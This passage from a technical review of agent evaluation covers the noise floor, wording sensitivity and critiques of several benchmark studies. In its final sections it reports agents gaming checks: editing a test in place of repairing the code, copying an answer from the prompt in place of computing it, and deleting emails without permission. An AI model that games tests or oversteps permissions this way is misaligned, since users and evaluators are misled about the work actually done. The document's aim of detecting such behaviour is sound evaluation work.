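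An evaluator can also run five wordings once each and count the tasks the agent completes under all of them. The first agent in the table would do so on only 33% of tasks even if wording had no effect. If the five wordings instead had success rates of 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, the result would be almost the same, at 30%. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator has to run each wording five times. The average pass^5 is then 43% for the agent that is sensitive to wording, well above its 30% across wordings, and still 33% for the agent that isn't.

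### Changed answers and changed steps

Answer inconsistency is the flip rate for a single variant compared with the original wording, so it includes run-to-run variation. *AgentDiff* adds a measure of how long a change persists within the trajectory, called cascade depth. Let s₁, s₂, … be the steps of the original run, s′₁, s′₂, … the steps of the run on the variant, and d the first position at which they differ. Cascade depth counts the consecutive later steps that match nothing in the rest of the original run:

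$$\text{depth} = \max\left\{\ell : s'_{d+j} \notin \{s_{d+1}, s_{d+2}, \ldots\} \text{ for every } j = 1, \ldots, \ell\right\}$$

Suppose both runs have five steps and first differ at step 2. If step 3 also differs but step 4 compares the same hotel prices as the original run, the depth is 1. If the steps never match the original run again, the depth is 3.

The main definition treats two steps as equal only if their text is identical apart from spacing. Language models rarely write a thought in the same words twice, so this definition may mostly count how many steps remain after the first difference. An agent that takes longer to finish would then have a deeper cascade even if it returned to the original plan. *AgentDiff* also uses a looser definition that matches steps by weighted word overlap.

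### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much agents' scores vary when nothing is changed, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They tested three open models in two harnesses, at the recommended temperature and at zero, and ran each of the 12 configurations on the full set ten times. Within a configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

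These spreads look small because gains and losses on different tasks cancel out. The earlier formula for the run term can be used to estimate the variation on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, averaged 34.4% in one harness with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If runs on different tasks are independent, the run term is about 0.015² × 500 = 0.11, roughly half the total variance of single outcomes. Two runs of the same setup would therefore disagree on about 22% of the tasks, though this estimate is rough because it comes from ten scores. The same agent had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

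Trajectories from the same prompt diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in the other harness, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. The first difference generally came within the first 1% of the trajectory. A change in an agent's first sentence after the prompt is reworded is therefore no evidence of prompt sensitivity, since rerunning an identical prompt usually changes that sentence too.

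Two runs with the same prompt at temperature zero show how such a difference can grow. Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, splits lists into pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but the agent then worded its plan differently in each. In one run it wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and looked in a single file. In the other it wrote "Let me check the Django source code" and searched a whole directory. The run with the narrower search put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the other succeeded.

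The harnesses in this experiment kept the full history, so the results leave out any variation that summaries would add.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran each of five newer models five times on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. The share of tasks that changed category at least once ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

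On a larger set of 87 tasks, run only with Sonnet 4.6, the model passed 19.3% of individual runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once (a pass@5 of 27.6%) but only 12 every time (a pass^5 of 13.8%). Most of the variation came from a few tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 across runs, compared with 0.350 for the tasks that changed category.

The noise floor may also change between experiments. Sediqin and colleagues found that 25% of the 87 tasks changed category in one set of runs, but 46% of a 50-task subset did so in a separate set with the same configuration. At the first rate, a random selection of 50 tasks would have contained about 13 unstable ones, but this subset had 23. Something in the hosted model or its environment may have changed between the two sets. An evaluator comparing wordings should therefore interleave their runs instead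 of finishing one wording before starting the next.

Rewording only the tasks that an agent has already passed is also risky, because some of those passes were lucky. Sediqin and colleagues examined 180 recorded passes by five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line. For 68 of these passes (38%), the model failed at least once over five runs of the same task. If an evaluator had reworded the task for each run, the same failures would have looked like strong prompt sensitivity.

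Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a true difference of 2 points on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine full runs of each agent, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs. The same numbers apply to each wording when comparing two wordings with one agent.

### Rewording the content or changing the presentation

*AgentDiff* is the largest of these studies to reword agents' tasks. It tests ten models on GSM8K, MATH and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. It runs each model with both a chain-of-thought prompt and ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions. Eight extra configurations compare sources of paraphrases, bringing the total to 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design.

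The study makes five kinds of variant. Two reword the content, by paraphrasing the whole question or replacing two or three common words with synonyms. The other three change the presentation, by reordering sentences, changing the layout or inserting an irrelevant sentence. (The paper reports 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 accepted variants, but one variant of each kind per question would give at most 7,650.)

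Rewording the content changed the answer more often than changing the presentation did, by an average of 19.69 points. This was true in 64 of the 68 combinations. The average compares variants that differ from the original by a similar number of characters, so larger edits don't explain the gap. Measuring the size of the edits in three other ways gave gaps of 19 to 21 points.

*AgentDiff* then examined 1,800 trajectories from an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B. The agent's first action was about as stable under content rewording as under presentation changes. From the second step on, its thoughts were 5.6 to 10.5 points less similar to those in the original run after content rewording than after presentation changes, and the cascade was 0.17 steps deeper. *AgentDiff* calls this pattern "stealth divergence" because checking only the first action would miss it.

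The pattern is plausible, since an agent can open the same document under two wordings and then look for different things in it. But the 0.17-step difference is small and didn't appear consistently in the ten original models. In those models, cascades after content rewording were 0.38 steps deeper on GSM8K, while the differences on MATH (+0.04) and HotpotQA (−0.17) could easily be chance.

### How far to trust the 19.69-point gap

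*AgentDiff* reports no repeated runs of identical prompts, so it can't show how much of either inconsistency rate is noise. This is less damaging to the gap between the two rates. Let E be the excess inconsistency due to wording and F the noise floor on the variants. The noise floor on the original prompt affects both rates equally and cancels, which leaves

$$\text{gap} = (E_{\text{content}} - E_{\text{presentation}}) + \frac{1}{2}(F_{\text{content}} - F_{\text{presentation}})$$

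Noise alone could produce a gap of 19.69 points only if the agents' noise floor were 39 points higher on reworded questions than on questions with a changed presentation. That is unlikely, although unclear paraphrases could make answers somewhat less consistent.

The paraphrases are a more serious concern. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote the paraphrases and synonym versions, and Qwen2.5-7B checked that the correct answer had not changed. The presentation changes came from fixed rules that preserved every number and unit. Accidental changes of meaning would therefore mostly affect content rewording and widen the gap. They could explain the whole gap only if at least a fifth of the reworded questions had a different correct answer. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked automatic paraphrases by hand, they rejected 10% to 16%, so errors of meaning could plausibly explain a good part of the gap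 but probably not all of it.

The results also vary greatly between subsets. In the table, the figure for Qwen alone and the averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published numbers.

| Combinations | Number | Average gap, in points | Positive gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68 | 19.69 | 64 |
| Without Qwen models | 48 | 11.10 | not given |
| Qwen models only | 20 | 40.3 | not given |
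| Original models in a later test | 28 | 4.7 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tested separately | 6 | 0.8 | 4 |

Qwen models raise the average substantially, and the eight extra configurations seem to be among the 20 Qwen combinations, so some results count the same model and benchmark more than once. Yet Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family, had almost no gap. It was tested to confirm that the gap appears mainly when a capable agent works on manageable tasks. Its gap was 1.08 points on those tasks and 0.38 points on harder ones, which provides little support for that claim. The paper reports a clear difference only after pooling these results with the original ones.

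The first and fourth rows also conflict. If only four of the 68 combinations lack a positive gap, a subset of 28 can't contain 14 that lack one. The later test must have used different data or a different calculation, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Scoring adds further doubt, because a second model that rejudged 1,486 decisions agreed only moderately with the original judge (κ = 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Using the second model's judgments, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 combinations, about what chance would produce. The samples were small, but a gap of nearly 20 points should have been positive in more of them.

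*AgentDiff* therefore gives some evidence that rewording content changes answers more often than changing presentation, but 19.69 points is probably too high as a general estimate. Rerunning each original prompt and having people check a few hundred paraphrases would make the result much easier to interpret.

It also seems to contradict *Brittlebench*, where paraphrases did little harm to most models and damaged words or padding did more harm. One reason may be that *Brittlebench* measured lost accuracy, while *AgentDiff* counts every changed answer, including gains and losses that cancel out. *AgentDiff* also counts switches from one wrong answer to another, and its smallest models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, probably gave many wrong answers. The paraphrases in *Brittlebench* came from GPT-4o, which writes much better than a 3B model. *AgentDiff* also didn't test typos.

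### Testing with pairs of equivalent tasks

Software testers often don't know the right output for a given input, but they may know how two outputs should relate. Metamorphic testing checks this relation. A route planner, for example, should find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A if all the roads run both ways. Similarly, an agent given two equivalent requests should produce equivalent results.

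De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, applied this idea to seven models and 19 multi-step science and mathematics problems. They compared eight conditions: the unchanged problem, a paraphrase, reordered facts, a longer version, a shorter version, an academic setting, a business setting, and a version with a contrasting scenario. Repeating the unchanged problem helps control for noise. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that the contrasting version doesn't strictly preserve the meaning, so it serves as a stress test.

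They scored each solution by the cosine similarity between its embedding and a reference solution's, and called a response stable if the score changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B was the most stable of the seven models. The table shows it alongside three larger models.

| Model | Similarity to the reference | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% |
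| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 79.6% |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't necessarily more robust. The evidence is weak, because similarity to a reference doesn't measure correctness. A solution with a wrong number can still have an embedding close to the reference's, and a correct solution by another method may look quite different from the reference. Among these four models, those whose solutions least resembled the reference were also the most stable, so a high stability rate may partly reflect solutions that were consistently unlike the reference.

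The percentages also match counts out of 152, which is 19 problems times all eight conditions. If 152 is the denominator, the stability rate combines the unchanged problem and the contrasting version with the true prompt variants, and the two Qwen models differ by only 15 responses. The models solved these problems without a tool loop, so the study tests reasoning more than agents.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents that use tools to book flights, schedule meetings, handle support tickets and place orders. A program checks the final state of the system instead of comparing text. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% on versions that could include synonyms, reordered conditions, paraphrases, irrelevant information and corrections partway through the request.

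Checking the final state is a much better test of equivalence than embedding similarity, because the agent may take any route that achieves the goal. But the experiment has only 20 tasks, with two runs per condition, and tests two old models. The figures also combine runs with and without deliberate tool failures. The altered requests mix rewording with distractions and corrections, so the 8.8-point fall does not isolate the effect of paraphrasing.

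### Instructions, settings and repeated runs

Wording is one of many things that can change an agent's result. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied five settings on four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are. The agent usually needed to find and operate a specialist model. The researchers ran all 432 combinations of settings five times on every task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

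About 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, and the other 46% was between configurations. These figures cover only genuine attempts, defined as runs that beat a trivial answer by a set margin. Across all completed runs, the share from repetition rises to about 61%.

The next table shows how much variance each setting explains on the three tasks where the specialist model outperforms the agent's own model. It reports partial η², which is the variance a setting explains divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance. The figures therefore don't add up to the 46%.

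| Setting | Classifying DNA | Galaxy distances | Folding RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the specialist model | 41% | 30% | 26% |
| Size of the agent's model | 8% | 1% | 15% |
| Whether it writes and keeps its reasoning | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Time limit | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to check its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, the prompts with more information told the agent first which specialist model to use, then how to load it, and finally how to do the whole task. The shorter prompts lacked these facts, so the row isn't evidence of prompt sensitivity. The experiment doesn't reword any of the instructions, and the effect of wording on these tasks remains unmeasured.

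Extra information also affected how much results varied between runs. On the galaxy task, about 90% of completed runs without it failed to beat the trivial answer by the required margin. With the full recipe, every completed run matched the specialist model's score. A vague request can therefore raise an agent's noise floor as well as lower its average score, so a noise floor measured on one version of a task shouldn't be reused for a more detailed version.

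Varying the instruction to check the answer is closer to a change of wording, though it also changes what the user asks for. The versions ranged from no mention of checking to telling the agent not to submit without convincing evidence. The strongest version raised the share of runs in which the agent checked its answer against reference data from 19% to only 22%. Giving the agent a tool that scored its answer roughly tripled that share, regardless of which version of the instruction it received.

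The ranking of settings may not hold for other models. The main experiment used three Qwen3.5 models. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most.

### The same result by a different route

A success score counts every passing run the same, however the agent got the test to pass. In the earlier request to "fix the date module so that its failing test passes", an agent can repair the module or edit the test. Suppose the test passes in 80% of runs under each of two wordings, but the agent edits the test in 5% of the passing runs with the first wording and 30% with the second. The agent then repairs the module in 76% of all runs with the first wording and only 56% with the second.

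Many changes in an agent's steps are harmless. If one run finds a file by name and another by searching its contents, the difference doesn't matter as long as both make the same repair using similar resources. An evaluator who counted every changed step as a failure would penalise the flexibility that lets agents recover from errors.

The steps an agent takes matter when the user cares about something the final check doesn't cover. In *ReliabilityBench*, the check for a flight booking confirms that the requested flight has the right status and passenger. As described, it would still pass if the agent had also booked a second flight. The email agent that deleted messages without permission is a similar case, because an inbox can end up tidy even if the agent ignored the user's condition.

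It also matters whether the agent did the work that its result is supposed to show. Sediqin and colleagues traced the values in agents' answers on Agents' Last Exam back to the commands they ran and the files they read. They found no legitimate source for the answer in 10 of 21 recorded passes by GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 of 22 by Claude Opus 5. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks for a value it was supposed to compute but had copied from the prompt, and it received full marks in only three of five repeated runs. If a rewording removed such a value from the prompt, the score might collapse, but the original score had never shown that the agent could do the task.

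An evaluator can measure changes of route by labeling trajectories blind, as with restatements, using a few predefined categories such as "repaired the module" and "edited the test". This labeling also catches code written only to satisfy a test, which the automatic answer tracing used by Sediqin and colleagues doesn't detect.

In the date-module example, the agent edits the test in 4% of all runs with one wording and 24% with the other. With 50 runs of each, the difference is about three standard errors. The success score is 80% for both wordings, so the difference would not show up there however many runs were done.
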